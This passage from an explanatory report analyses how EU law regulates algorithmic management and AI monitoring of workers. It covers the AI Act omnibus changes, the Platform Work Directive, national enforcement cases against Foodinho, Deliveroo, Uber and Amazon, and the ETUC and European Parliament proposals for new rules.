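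The AI Act already contained a similar rule before the omnibus, but the later date gives suppliers another 16 months to release products that benefit from it. Many suppliers update their software often, so a lot will depend on how large a change must be to count as significant. Public authorities cannot use the exemption indefinitely, because high-risk systems intended for them must comply by 2 August 2030.

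The omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Employers that use AI previously had to ensure, as far as possible, that staff who operate it understood it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. This could affect the supervisors who interpret scores. In the British call centres, many of them had only a limited grasp of the software.

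### The dispute about machinery

In August 2026, Romani and an ETUC colleague, Claes-Mikael Ståhl, criticised a different part of the omnibus in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). They describe a forklift truck whose AI is supposed to detect people and brake. The system fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault.

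Until 2026, the AI Act's high-risk requirements were due to apply directly to such a safety system. According to the official text, the omnibus moved machinery to a part of the act where most of those requirements do not apply. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, the EU law on the safety of machines. A manufacturer should then not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, as the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*.

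Ståhl and Romani worry that the Commission will produce weaker rules, and they call the period until the new rules arrive a limbo. Workers did not lose a protection they already had, though, because the AI Act's requirements for machinery had not started to apply. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028, when the Act's requirements for other products with high-risk AI also take effect. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will be covered no later than those products, although both will have to comply a year later than originally planned.

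The second complaint is stronger. Under the omnibus, the Commission must reflect the "relevant" requirements on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, which leaves it some discretion. The articles it must reflect do not include the one on deployers. An employer with an AI forklift may therefore never have to give workers the notice required by the AI Act, though under older safety law the employer must still inform and train the people who use the machine.

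Ståhl and Romani also warn that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could exclude AI-supported braking. The current definition covers it because an emergency brake is meant to prevent injury. Software that only calculates a picking target is not machinery, so none of this affects it.

### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive covers a small part of the workforce because it applies only to digital labour platforms, which use automated systems to organise work that customers request. According to the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*, the directive created the EU's first algorithmic transparency duties.

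The Platform Work Directive applies to software with or without AI. A platform must tell people which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, what data these systems use and what their main criteria are. It may not process data on people's emotional or psychological state, whether the data comes from their voices or their written messages. It also may not collect data while they are not working, or use data to predict whether they will join a union.

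Only a human may decide to suspend or close someone's account, and the platform must give that person the reasons in writing. They can ask for a review, which the platform must normally answer within two weeks. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how its automated systems affect working conditions, with workers' representatives taking part.

For platform workers who count as employees, the directive also requires the platform to assess the risks its systems pose to safety and health, including psychosocial risks. The platform may not use those systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers. This is the closest EU law comes to a rule against software that makes people work too hard, and it has no equivalent for workers such as parcel sorters in ordinary warehouses.

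Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, although 6 December was the date mentioned in connection with the April meeting. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), published two days before the deadline, urged governments to adopt the necessary laws. In a country that has not done so, a courier generally cannot rely on the directive against a private platform, because directives bind governments, not companies.

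### Safety and health at work

The framework directive on safety and health dates from 1989 and mentions neither algorithms nor psychosocial risks. But it requires employers to protect workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work", which includes mental health and how the employer organises work.

Employers must assess the risks and, where possible, remove them at the source. They must adapt the work to the individual, partly to reduce the effects of "work at a predetermined work-rate". The drafters probably had assembly lines in mind, but the phrase applies equally to a scanner with a countdown. Employers of any size must also consult workers or their representatives on how new technology will affect safety and health.

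The directive already requires risk assessments in general terms, although Romani called for mandatory ones as though they would be new. It does not require employers to examine how software sets targets, and it does not specify which method to use or what result would be unacceptable. An employer could assess the floor, shelves and lifting equipment in a warehouse without ever looking at the targets. That would probably fall short of the directive, but nothing in the text makes the omission obvious to the employer or to an inspector.

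A related 1990 directive protects people who work at screens. It forbids employers to use a "quantitative or qualitative checking facility" without the workers' knowledge. This rule covers much of today's office monitoring, but employers comply as long as workers know about the checks.

Pape reports that the Commission is considering whether to update the rules on workplaces to cover telework and digital tools, and that it could also address psychosocial risks.

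### Informing and consulting employees

The 2002 directive on information and consultation applies to companies with at least 50 employees or to workplaces with at least 20, depending on which threshold the member state chose. Employers must inform and consult employees' representatives about decisions likely to cause "substantial changes in work organisation". Introducing a system that scores every call would normally qualify.

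Consultation must happen early enough to influence the decision. The employer must meet the workers' representatives, give a reasoned response to their opinion and try to reach an agreement. If the two sides don't agree, EU law lets the employer go ahead. Some national laws are stronger. In Germany, a works council can stop an employer from introducing technology that monitors employees until the two sides agree or an arbitration body decides.

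The directive does not cover a company with 15 employees. In practice, it also does not reach many larger workplaces, because they have no worker representatives. The GDPR and the safety rules still apply in both cases, but there may be nobody to discuss the system with management on the workers' behalf.

### Example 1: A call centre that scores tone of voice

A hypothetical call centre with 200 employees wants to know how friendly its agents are. It considers several products, which EU law treats very differently.

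| What the software does | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Infers from agents' voices whether they are friendly or angry, and adds this to their monthly score | Banned |
| Does the same for an agent's private practice, with no effect on the job | Permitted, according to the Commission's guidelines |
| Infers from callers' voices whether they are angry, and warns the agent | Regulated; the company must tell callers |
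| Uses AI to rate the words in a transcript | Regulated; high-risk duties from December 2027 for new systems |
| Uses a simple formula to calculate the average length of each agent's calls | Regulated by data protection and employment law, but not by the AI Act |

The third product needs some care because the recording also contains the agent's voice. The company should separate the two speakers and keep the agent's emotions out of any score.

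If the company chooses the transcript program, it can probably show a legitimate interest under the GDPR in checking service quality, but it has to explain why it needs to score all calls rather than a sample. It must tell the agents about the scoring, limit who can see the results and delete them when it no longer needs them. Because the program evaluates people systematically, the company should also assess the effects on them before using it.

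Whether Article 22 applies depends on how the scores are used. If a low average score automatically cancels an agent's bonus, it may apply if the loss is large enough to count as significant. If a supervisor listens to the calls and decides, it probably doesn't apply. If the supervisor has no time to listen and confirms every result, the agent has a good argument, based on the credit-scoring ruling, that the program made the decision.

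The safety rules require the company to consider whether constant scoring could harm agents' health and to consult them about it. The 2002 directive also requires it to consult their representatives, because it has more than 50 employees. From December 2027, the AI Act would also require a formal notice and trained human oversight, unless the program was already on the market by then and keeps the same design.

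If the company does all this, it may score every word its agents say. An agent whose pay depends on the scores could question an individual score in several ways, but would have no general right under EU law to work without being scored.

### Example 2: A warehouse that raises its targets every week

In a hypothetical warehouse with 300 employees, pickers have a target of 100 items an hour. A simple formula raises the target by 1% every week. After 20 weeks the target is 122 items an hour, and pickers have less than 30 seconds for each item, down from 36.

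The company deletes the times of individual scans at the end of each shift and keeps only hourly averages, for one week. It explains the formula to everyone and carries out an impact assessment. If someone misses the target, a manager decides what to do after a proper conversation with them. The system would probably satisfy the GDPR, but a picker would still have to collect 122 items an hour.

The GDPR limits what an employer may know about a worker far more than what the employer may ask the worker to do. A lawyer could argue that the harm to workers outweighs the company's interest in the data, but the company could calculate the target from the whole warehouse's output without identifying anyone.

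The AI Act does not apply, because the formula follows a rule that a person wrote. If the company replaced the formula with an AI model that also evaluates each picker, the system would be high-risk. The provider would then have to consider foreseeable risks to health, and the company would have to arrange human oversight. But the act sets no maximum pace. The Platform Work Directive's rule against undue pressure does not cover the pickers either, because they do not work through a platform.

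The company has to consult the workers' representatives when it introduces the system, since it changes how people work. It is less clear whether it must consult them again every week. A single 1% increase in pace takes about a third of a second off the time for each item and hardly looks like a substantial change, but 20 of them make the work 22% faster.

The framework directive on safety and health gives the pickers their best argument. The company must assess how the rising pace affects people, and if it finds them skipping breaks or getting hurt, it must deal with the cause. But the directive does not set a maximum number of items an hour. A target of 122 may be safe where robots bring small boxes to a workbench and dangerous where people walk between shelves and lift heavy ones. The employer first decides what is safe, and the target stays in place unless workers, an inspector or a court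 get it changed.

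## Have the existing rules been enforced?

Authorities and courts have enforced the GDPR against several well-known companies that manage workers with software. But the cases are few and slow, and judges have sometimes accepted the monitoring itself while objecting to how long data was kept or to a lack of real human review. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work has been in force for 22 months, and no authority appears to have announced a penalty under it. If "out of control" means that nobody applies the rules, it is too strong for the GDPR and closer to the truth for the AI Act.

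| Case | What the company did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Foodinho, Italy, 2021 | Scored riders and gave them no way to contest the outcome | Fine of €2.6 million |
| Deliveroo, Italy, 2021 | Scored riders and allocated work without enough transparency | Fine of €2.5 million |
| Uber, Netherlands, 2023 | Deactivated drivers after a symbolic human review | Court of appeal found against Uber |
| Amazon, Germany, 2023 | Recorded workers' performance minute by minute | Court allowed it; the authority appealed |
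| Foodinho, Italy, 2024 | Tracked riders off duty and repeated earlier breaches | Fine of €5 million |
| Amazon, France, 2023–2025 | Measured gaps between scans and stored the results for 31 days | Measurement lawful, storage unlawful; fine cut from €32 million to €15 million |

The Italian amounts are those the authority imposed, before any appeal.

### Delivery platforms in Italy

Foodinho runs the Glovo delivery app in Italy. Its software decided which riders could book the best shifts and who received each order. In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority, Garante Privacy, fined the company €2.6 million in the authority's first decision about riders, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021). The app recorded each rider's location every 15 seconds. Riders had no procedure for having a person review a decision,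 even one that excluded them from work.

The authority also ordered Foodinho to make sure its algorithms did not discriminate and to check the data they used, such as estimated delivery times and customer feedback. If the app underestimates how long a hilly route takes, for example, riders on that route will look slow and may get fewer orders. Foodinho had to make most of the changes within 60 days, according to GRC World Forums.

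Six weeks after the Foodinho decision, Garante Privacy fined Deliveroo €2.5 million, as Compliance Week's *Italian DPA fines Deliveroo $3M for worker privacy violations* reported. It had started the case on its own initiative and inspected the company in June 2019, just over two years before the decision.

Foodinho's second fine shows that the first one did not solve the problem. The new investigation began after a rider died during a delivery and the company deactivated the rider's account (Kennedy and Perala, 2024, *Finding GDPR Violations, Italian Regulator Preemptively Prohibits Firm's Use of Facial Recognition*). In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho €5 million, or about €143 per rider, for breaches affecting more than 35,000 riders.

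Some of the breaches resembled those of 2021. When Foodinho blocked an account, its standard message still did not tell the rider how to contest the decision. The app also sent location data to other companies without telling riders, and until August 2023 it tracked them even when the app was closed, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*.

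This time the authority's orders were more specific. According to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024), Foodinho had to rewrite its messages, have trained staff check the algorithms' decisions, show an icon whenever GPS was on, and switch GPS off when the app was only running in the background. Riders can check whether the icon appears without any technical knowledge, but it is harder for them to check whether a company has met a general duty to be transparent.

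### Uber's human review

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whom Uber had locked out of its app. The court found Uber's human review of such deactivations merely symbolic, according to Bastigkeit Ericstam's article in OnLabor. Some months later, the Court of Justice ruled similarly on credit scoring.

The finding could help employees outside the platform economy, but they would have to prove that their own employer's review is just as empty. The best evidence would be records of how often a manager overrules the software and how long each review takes, but the employer holds them.

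### Amazon's warehouses in France

The French case began with complaints from employees, according to Vie publique's *Surveillance des salariés* (2024). The data protection authority, the CNIL, inspected Amazon's sites in November 2019 and fined the company €32 million in December 2023. It objected mainly to three indicators that used scanner data to flag interruptions and very fast work.

Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. On 23 December 2025, the court ruled that the indicators did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required. It also found that they did not excessively harm workers' privacy or their right to healthy and safe working conditions, according to *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a summary by ACA-Europe, the association of Europe's supreme administrative courts.

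PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* gives the court's reasons. The court treated the 1.25-second indicator as a way to find storage errors, not as a rule about how fast people should work, and the idle-time indicator applied only after ten minutes without a scan. A system that flagged every two-minute pause all day might not pass the same test.

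The court ruled against Amazon on data storage. Amazon had kept all the quality and productivity indicators for 31 days and could not show why it needed each of them for that long. The court called this serious negligence and set the fine at €15 million, which also covered breaches Amazon had not contested, including its failure to inform temporary workers properly about how it used their data.

During the proceedings, Amazon said it would change the indicators and store the data for less time. After the ruling, it could lawfully go back to measuring French warehouse workers with the old indicators, but not to keeping all the indicator data for 31 days.

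### Amazon's warehouse in Winsen

A German court had already accepted even more continuous monitoring. Lower Saxony's data protection commissioner (LfD Niedersachsen) had banned Amazon from collecting up-to-the-minute data on the quantity and quality of each employee's work at its Winsen warehouse. The Hanover administrative court overturned the ban on 9 February 2023.

The law firm Heuking describes the court's reasoning in *Unlimited Monitoring of Employees?!* (2023). Depending on the season, 1,700 to 2,200 people worked in the warehouse, which sent out about 153 packages a minute. An order had to reach the carrier within around four hours. The court accepted that managers needed live data to spot a backlog and move people to it, and that no less intrusive method would work. It also accepted the use of individual data for training and feedback.

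This second point is more open to question. A manager moving ten people from packing to picking has to know that picking is behind, but doesn't necessarily need each person's results from several weeks earlier. The court thought feedback based only on group averages would be less useful to both employees and Amazon. It also decided that the monitoring did not put workers under constant pressure to perform.

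Barbara Thiel, then the data protection commissioner, disagreed. In LfD Niedersachsen's *Urteil zur Beschäftigtendatenerhebung bei Amazon Winsen* (2023), she said the pressure on workers outweighed the company's economic interest. Heuking, which advises businesses, called the court's standard "extremely generous" and warned other employers not to assume it would apply to them. It pointed to a 2017 ruling in which Germany's Federal Labour Court rejected software that secretly recorded everything an employee typed. At Winsen, employees knew about the tracking.

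The Hanover court let Amazon keep performance data for three months, but the French court later found 31 days too long. Both courts applied the GDPR's standards, but they examined different data and different reasons for keeping it. An employer that operates in both countries can't assume that a retention period a court accepted in one is safe in the other.

Correctiv's *Nach Urteil zur Mitarbeiterkontrolle bei Amazon* reported that the commissioner appealed. It is unclear how the appeal ended, so the judgment should carry less weight than a final ruling by a higher court. Part of its legal basis has also weakened, because the court relied mainly on a general German provision on employees' data that the Federal Labour Court found too vague in May 2025. But the Hanover judges added that Amazon's tracking would be lawful under the GDPR alone, so the result might not change.

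### What a breach costs

Courts can reduce the largest fines. In 2020 the Lower Saxony authority fined an online electronics retailer €10.4 million for filming its staff. The cameras covered work, sales and break areas, according to Clyde & Co's *Record Reduction* (2026). A regional court confirmed the breach in 2024 but cut the fine to €700,000. In December 2025 a higher court raised it to €900,000, less than 9% of the original amount, according to heise online's *notebooksbilliger.de sues to reduce GDPR fine from 10.4 million to 900,000 euros*.

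Both courts classed the filming as a breach of low severity. The authority was surprised, and wrote in its annual report, LfD Niedersachsen's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*, that the courts had used less than a third of the range for fines even at that level. The case concerned cameras rather than algorithms, but if courts treat large-scale filming of staff as minor, an employer may expect them to be at least as lenient about a spreadsheet of scan times.

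The authority's other fines for filming employees in 2025 were much smaller. It fined a logistics company €46,500 and a petrol station operator €11,200. Its fines that year totalled about €705,000, including €485,000 in a single case about a bank's advertising.

In another case, the authority fined a company €4.3 million in 2023 because it believed the company had not properly informed its employees about the use of their data. A court acquitted the company in February 2025. Only the public prosecutor could appeal, and the appeal had to be withdrawn because no prosecutor had signed the written grounds. A few months later an administrative court found a breach on the disputed point, but its ruling could not reinstate the fine. The commissioner wants the right to conduct such appeals, which Germany's competition authorities already have.

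The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, an online database of GDPR penalties, listed 3,059 fines across Europe, of which 213, or about 7%, were in its "employment" category. Its *Foodinho Srl* page ranks the company's second fine fourth in that category. The true number of employment fines is probably higher, because authorities do not publish every fine and the database files Amazon's French fine under industry and commerce. But the category covers more than algorithmic management.

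### Who enforces the AI Act?

The ban on emotion recognition needs national authorities that can investigate. In its annual report, presented in August 2026, the Lower Saxony authority called Germany's law to implement the AI Act overdue. The federal government planned to assign most supervision to the Bundesnetzagentur, but the commissioner argued that the states should supervise AI in their own administrations.

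The lack of penalties could mean that employers have stopped using banned systems, that they never used them much, or that nobody has checked for them. Agents often can't tell whether software rates their words or their voice. To find out, an inspector would need the supplier's documentation and probably access to the system.

Data protection authorities already have this kind of power, but they are busy. Lower Saxony's authority received 4,022 complaints in 2025, 70% more than the year before. It thinks chatbots are part of the reason, because people use them to find out how to complain and often to draft the letter. That makes it easier for a worker to report an employer, but many complaints made this way are incomplete and take longer to deal with. Only 20 complaints were about operators of AI systems, while more than 750 were about private video cameras, such as those pointing at a neighbour's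 garden.

### What German works councils can block

Workers who can influence a system before it starts do not have to wait for an authority to act. German employees in workplaces with at least five staff can elect a works council, which represents everyone there, union members or not. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing or using technical equipment designed to monitor behaviour or performance. This right is called co-determination.

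German courts apply the rule to any equipment that can be used for monitoring, even if the employer bought it for another reason. A warehouse scanner therefore counts, with or without AI. If the two sides can't agree, the process is as follows:

1. Either side can take the dispute to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair.
2. The board can approve the system, usually with conditions, and its decision binds both sides.
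3. If the employer starts using the system without an agreement or a decision, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

The council can therefore delay a system and bargain over it, but it can't count on blocking it permanently. In a hypothetical call centre, management wants to score every call and use the scores to set bonuses. The council might accept scoring only for training, if individuals aren't ranked and the data is deleted after 30 days. Management would probably prefer that to months of proceedings before the board, and the agents would know what the software may be used for.

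The lawyer Moos (2025) describes a case, heard by the EU's Court of Justice and then the Federal Labour Court, about whether an employer could send employees' data to its parent company on the basis of a works agreement. The company wanted to test new personnel software, and the agreement allowed it to transfer details such as names and work contact information. But the company also sent data the agreement did not cover, including salaries and private addresses. In May 2025 the Federal Labour Court awarded the employee who had sued €200 in damages. The agreement had set a limit that a court could enforce, but €200 alone would not deter many companies.

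Works councils don't always want less monitoring. At Winsen, the current and former chairs testified for Amazon, saying that every employee understood why the work required tracking data. The Dortmund chair has been much more critical of Amazon. Co-determination gives employees' representatives a say, which they may use to approve a system that a regulator thinks is unlawful.

### Countries with weaker rights

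Italy has a similar safeguard. Under a 1970 law, employers can use tools capable of monitoring workers remotely only if they have a legitimate purpose and either a union agreement or authorisation from the labour inspectorate. Foodinho received its second fine partly because it had not started this procedure. The call centre company Konecta Italia, by contrast, negotiated its agreement on AI with a union in 2025.

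Elsewhere, employers may only have to inform workers, or consult their representatives before deciding. Polish law, for example, requires an employer to tell staff about monitoring at least two weeks before it begins, but this notice does not give them a veto. In a German warehouse, by contrast, the works council could refuse to let a tracking system start until management had agreed on what happens to people who miss a target.

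The German model also has gaps. Many workplaces have no works council because nobody has organised an election. A council in a small company may not have anyone who can examine complicated software, though since 2021 German law has let councils bring in an expert at the employer's expense when they have to assess AI.

### How breaches come to light

Workers can complain only about monitoring they know of or suspect, and cameras are fairly easy to notice. In November 2025 the Lower Saxony authority joined police and customs officers on unannounced inspections of cafés, bars, kiosks and other businesses. Almost all had cameras, and most of the systems appeared to break the rules, often because they filmed break rooms or work areas. The inspections were part of an operation against organised crime, so the businesses were not a random sample. Even so, the officials could see many of the problems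 as soon as they walked in.

Software is much harder to inspect. Technical researchers analysed the internet traffic from Glovo's app and found that it was sharing data, according to *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, an article from EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. A rider looking at the screen would have seen nothing unusual. Italy's data protection authority used a specialist unit of the financial police for its official inspections, according to Garante Privacy (2024).

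Authorities in other countries could use the Italian findings to check the app there, but nothing obliges them to, which wastes scarce expertise. If one authority has spent two years working out how an app handles location data, a second could start with the same tests and find out fairly quickly whether its country's version does the same.

The CNIL had obtained precise thresholds and storage periods because it could demand them. The MEPs who toured Amazon's warehouses in October 2026 lacked that power. They learned almost nothing about how the company monitors its staff, according to the introduction to Andersson's article.

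Employees who discover unlawful monitoring may still lose their jobs over what it recorded. German courts can sometimes accept such evidence in a dismissal case, as ntv's *Unzulässig überwacht* (2026) explains. An employer might then face a modest fine for the monitoring and still win the case.

All six cases in the table were mainly about data protection law, and none ended with an order to lower a target. Labour inspectorates enforce the safety rules that could lead to such an order, but there is much less public evidence of how they deal with algorithmic management. To challenge a rising target, an inspector would need to understand the formula and scan data behind it as well as the lifting and walking it requires, and few inspectors are likely to have training in both.

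## What new rules do the ETUC and Parliament want?

The ETUC wants an EU directive that would let workers overturn automated decisions and require employers to involve unions when they introduce software to manage staff and to assess the risks first. It also wants a second directive on psychosocial risks. Parliament's resolution of 17 December 2025 supports much of the first directive and is more specific about which data employers may not use. But it would give workers' representatives only a right to be consulted, and MEPs voted to delete the word "legislative" from their request to the Commission.

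The April release that EAKL republished lists five demands for an AI at work act. In December 2025 the ETUC made a sixth demand, to prevent a few technology companies from dominating the market, but it left this out in April. The ETUC's *Blueprint to deliver quality jobs* (2025) and its reply to the Commission's consultation on the Quality Jobs Act (ETUC, 2026) give more detail.

| Issue | ETUC | Parliament |
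|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Right to challenge and overturn them | Right to an explanation and a human review; only people may decide on hiring, dismissal, pay and discipline |
| Information | Use, logic and effects of the system, and access to data for unions | Purpose, effects, types of data and human oversight |
| Role of unions | Mandatory involvement and a joint body with management | Consultation before the employer introduces or updates a system |
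| Banned data | Psychological data and personal data unrelated to work | A longer list that includes emotions, biometric data and private messages |
| Health | Risk assessment before use, accountability for harm, and a separate law on psychosocial risks | Risk assessment within existing safety duties |
| Pace of work | Ban on "excessive workload targets" | No specific limit |

### Overturning a decision

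The ETUC calls its first demand "human in command". The right to "challenge and overturn" decisions probably means that a call centre agent could take a score to a person with the authority to change it, although read literally it would let the agent cancel any score they disliked. The ETUC does not say who makes the final decision if the person reviewing the score agrees with the software.

The GDPR already lets people contest some decisions that software makes alone, but only those with significant effects. Under the ETUC's rule, employers would also need a way to review everyday decisions, such as a low score or an unpopular shift. If each of 200 agents challenged two decisions a month and each review took 15 minutes, supervisors would spend 100 hours a month on reviews, more than half of a full-time job.

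Under Parliament's resolution, only a person could hire or dismiss someone, renew or end a contract, change someone's pay or take disciplinary action. The worker could then ask for a review. Software could still make other decisions, such as allocating tasks or setting shifts. Workers would have a right to an explanation of these decisions, and could ask for a review if they believed a decision infringed their rights.

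This last condition makes Parliament's version narrower than the ETUC's. An agent who gets 62 instead of 75 because the program misheard a sentence has good reason to complain, but may struggle to name a right the program infringed. If a review found an infringement, the employer would have to put it right and pay adequate compensation, and might also have to change the system or stop using it. Workers or their representatives could ask for a review of a whole system if they had good reason to suspect bias or a danger to health.

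The rule on pay would need clearer wording. In some British call centres, scores affect monthly bonuses. If every new bonus counts as a change in pay, a manager would have to decide each one, even when the formula is simple and everyone has agreed to it. If the rule covers only changes to the basic wage, software could keep cutting bonuses by itself.

Parliament also wants reviewers to have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and says oversight must not be "merely a formalistic exercise". That would rule out the kind of symbolic review the Amsterdam court found at Uber, but the resolution does not say how much time a reviewer must have.

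### Information for workers and data for unions

Few workers seem to benefit from their existing right to a copy of their data, though some of the others may never have asked for one. The ETUC cites the Special Eurobarometer on AI and work, in which 12% said their employer had given them access to their personal data and 6% said they had seen the results of the automated analysis.

The ETUC's second demand would require employers to explain a system's logic and effects, and to give unions access to relevant data. Union access would be the bigger change, because a warehouse picker who sees only their own scans can tell that they missed a target, but not whether everyone else did too. With data on the whole warehouse, a union could show, for example, that the share of workers who missed the target rose from 10% to 40% after the employer changed the formula. In a call centre, it could compare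 the scores of agents with different accents. Because workers have a right to privacy, the employer would usually have to remove names or combine the figures before sharing them.

Parliament wants employers to provide the following information in writing:

- what the system is for, how it works and which decisions it makes or supports
- how it affects working conditions and employment status
- what types of data it uses, why, and who receives them
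- how people oversee it
- what training and support workers will get

Workers would receive this information by their first working day, before any change that substantially affects their working conditions, and whenever they or their representatives ask. Job applicants would receive information about automated decisions when they apply.

Parliament limits the description of the system to what workers need to do their jobs, understand how it influences decisions about them, and exercise their rights. An employer could argue that pickers need to know their target and roughly how the software sets it, but not the exact formula. Workers' representatives could ask for clarification and further details, but the resolution does not give them the access to underlying data that the ETUC wants.

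### Involving unions

Larger employers must already consult workers' representatives about substantial changes in how they organise work, but can go ahead even if the two sides disagree. The ETUC wants union involvement to be mandatory. In its consultation reply, it asks for a rule explicitly requiring member states to make companies set up a "governing structure" in which workers and management discuss the introduction and use of AI. It says Parliament made a similar request in 2023, during the negotiations on the AI Act.

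A permanent joint body would change less in Germany, where works councils can already delay a monitoring system, than in a country where the employer only has to give notice. Its effect would also depend on its powers. "Involvement" could mean that the body only discusses a system and management still decides, or that the body has to agree to it, which would give every member state something close to German co-determination.

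The ETUC told MEPs in October 2025 that unions and employers should negotiate rules on data collection, privacy and surveillance. It also wanted workers to have influence during research and development, before an employer buys anything. That would be hard to arrange, because a call centre's software may come from a supplier in another country that has never dealt with the centre's union.

In its reply to the Commission, the ETUC also says it wants the Quality Jobs Act to require mechanisms for sharing the productivity gains from AI and algorithmic management, for example through higher wages or shorter hours without loss of pay. Under such a rule, if a program let 50 clerks do the same work in 36 hours a week instead of 40, the employer could not keep the whole gain. Parliament did not recommend anything like this.

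Parliament's main proposal on unions would change the existing duty to consult. A new or updated system that directly affected pay, evaluation, working arrangements, tasks or working time would automatically count as a substantial change. Employers could no longer avoid consultation by calling the software a minor technical matter. They would have to discuss its effects on workload, work intensity and health, its possible bias, and the data it collects.

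Even under this rule, the company running the hypothetical warehouse might not have to consult again each time the target rises by 1%, since it could argue that nobody had updated the system. Workers' representatives would therefore do best to ask at the first consultation what the target will be after 20 weeks. The company could still go ahead after consulting them, and the size thresholds in the 2002 directive would presumably still exclude many small employers.

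### Banning intrusive practices

The ETUC's fourth demand is a ban on practices such as processing psychological data or personal data unrelated to work. A ban on processing psychological data would probably close the AI Act's loophole for software that uses a transcript to label an agent angry or frustrated. It is less clear whether the ban would cover a program that only checks whether the agent said "please".

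Parliament's list is longer and easier to apply. It would prohibit employers from collecting or otherwise processing:

- workers' emotional, psychological or neurological states, cognitive activity or biometric data
- private communications, including those with colleagues and workers' representatives, unless the law requires it or someone's vital interests are at stake
- data about workers while they are off duty or in private spaces, and live location data beyond what the work strictly requires
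- data for predicting whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union
- sensitive data as defined by the GDPR, such as data on health, religion or political opinions, and guesses about them

Much of this would give other workers the protection that platform workers already have. The bans would also apply during recruitment and to software that does not use AI. In the introduction to the resolution, Parliament says employers should not be able to rely on consent for automated monitoring or decisions.

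Some of these bans may be too broad. A lorry camera that detects when the driver is falling asleep may use biometric data or measure cognitive activity, and the first ban has no exception for safety. A scheduling program may need health data to keep a pregnant worker off night shifts. Parliament probably did not intend to prohibit either, so the Commission would need to write exceptions.

Neither the ETUC's fourth demand nor Parliament's list would stop an employer from timing every scan or scoring every call, as long as the data concerned only work and the score did not measure emotion.

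### Risk assessment and accountability

The ETUC's fifth demand would make employers assess the risks of an AI system before using it, which existing safety law requires only in general terms. The warehouse would have to work out in advance how handling 122 items an hour would affect workers' backs and breaks. An inspector could then compare the assessment with the injury records. The ETUC also wants workers and their representatives to take part in assessments, so that suppliers and employers are not left to check themselves.

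"Accountability for harm" is the least developed part of the list. In its letter to MEPs, the ETUC criticised the Commission for withdrawing the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to claim compensation for damage caused by AI. It feared that workers who operate a system could be blamed instead of the companies that develop it or decide how to use it. It also wanted companies to be held accountable for conditions in the supply chain, where people prepare data for AI systems, often for low pay. An employer that only subscribes to a scheduling program may not know who those people are.

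Parliament would make employers include algorithmic management in their existing safety procedures, in cooperation with workers' representatives. Employers would have to consider accidents, psychosocial and ergonomic risks, and "undue pressure" on workers, and use the software without endangering health. The main text of the resolution calls for an assessment whenever an employer introduces a system or changes it significantly. Parliament recommends compensation for workers whose rights an automated decision has infringed, but no general rule on who pays when a system makes someone ill.

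### A separate law on psychosocial risks

Software is only one source of stress. A care home with too few staff can exhaust its workers without using any software. The ETUC says psychosocial risks must not become a "sub-issue of digitalisation", so it wants a second directive. Estelle Ceulemans's draft report for Parliament's employment committee also calls for one.

The ETUC's most far-reaching demands on monitoring are in its November 2025 blueprint, under psychosocial risks rather than AI. The blueprint would ban digital surveillance, individual productivity rankings and performance league tables. A ban on league tables would probably end the game MEPs saw at one Amazon warehouse, which let workers find out who was fastest. A ban on rankings might also affect targets based on the fastest quarter of a team, because the employer has to rank workers by speed to calculate them.

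The ETUC does not seem to want a complete ban on digital surveillance, which would outlaw even useful records such as a haulage company's log of driving hours. Elsewhere in the same document, it accepts monitoring of teleworkers for "lawful, proportionate purposes". It has yet to explain which surveillance should be allowed and which should be banned.

The blueprint would also prohibit "excessive workload targets". This ban would address the biggest gap in current law more directly than any of the five demands for an AI at work act, but its effect would depend on how a law defines "excessive". No single number would suit every warehouse, so a law could require employers to show that people can meet a target for a whole shift, with breaks, without getting hurt.

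Another proposal is to reverse the burden of proof. An agent who sues over burnout would usually have to show that the job caused it. Under the proposal, the employer would have to show that it did not. Stress usually has several causes, so either side could find its case impossible to prove. The outcome of many disputes could therefore depend on which side has the burden.

In its January 2026 reply, the ETUC proposes milder measures on psychosocial risks. Employers would have a clear duty to prevent these risks as they do physical ones, and would have to manage workloads and include psychosocial factors in risk assessments. The ETUC also wants better-staffed labour inspectorates, protection for workers who complain, and recognition of the resulting illnesses as occupational diseases. The list does not include a ban on rankings or a reversed burden of proof. But the ETUC rejects merely adding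 a few provisions to the old directives on workplaces and screens, which it says were designed for other kinds of risk.

### Who would be covered, and who would check?

Parliament wants the rules to apply to every worker and employer in the EU, and to give agency workers the same protection as permanent staff. It takes its definition of algorithmic management from the Platform Work Directive, which the ETUC calls a "blueprint". The definition covers automated systems that monitor workers or make or support decisions about them, whether or not the systems use AI. The rules would therefore cover the simple formula in the warehouse, although the AI Act does not apply to it.

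The draft that Andrzej Buła, Parliament's rapporteur, presented in June 2025 covered self-employed people who work alone as well as workers, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Committee Recommends Commission to Propose EU Directive on Algorithmic Management*. The adopted recommendations refer only to workers, so a freelance translator whose client uses software to score each text might get no protection from them.

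The rules would apply to small companies too, but their duties should be in proportion to their size and resources, the technology they use and the level of risk. A café with a shift-planning app should have much lighter duties than a warehouse that times every scan. Parliament also wants member states to give smaller employers guidance and support.

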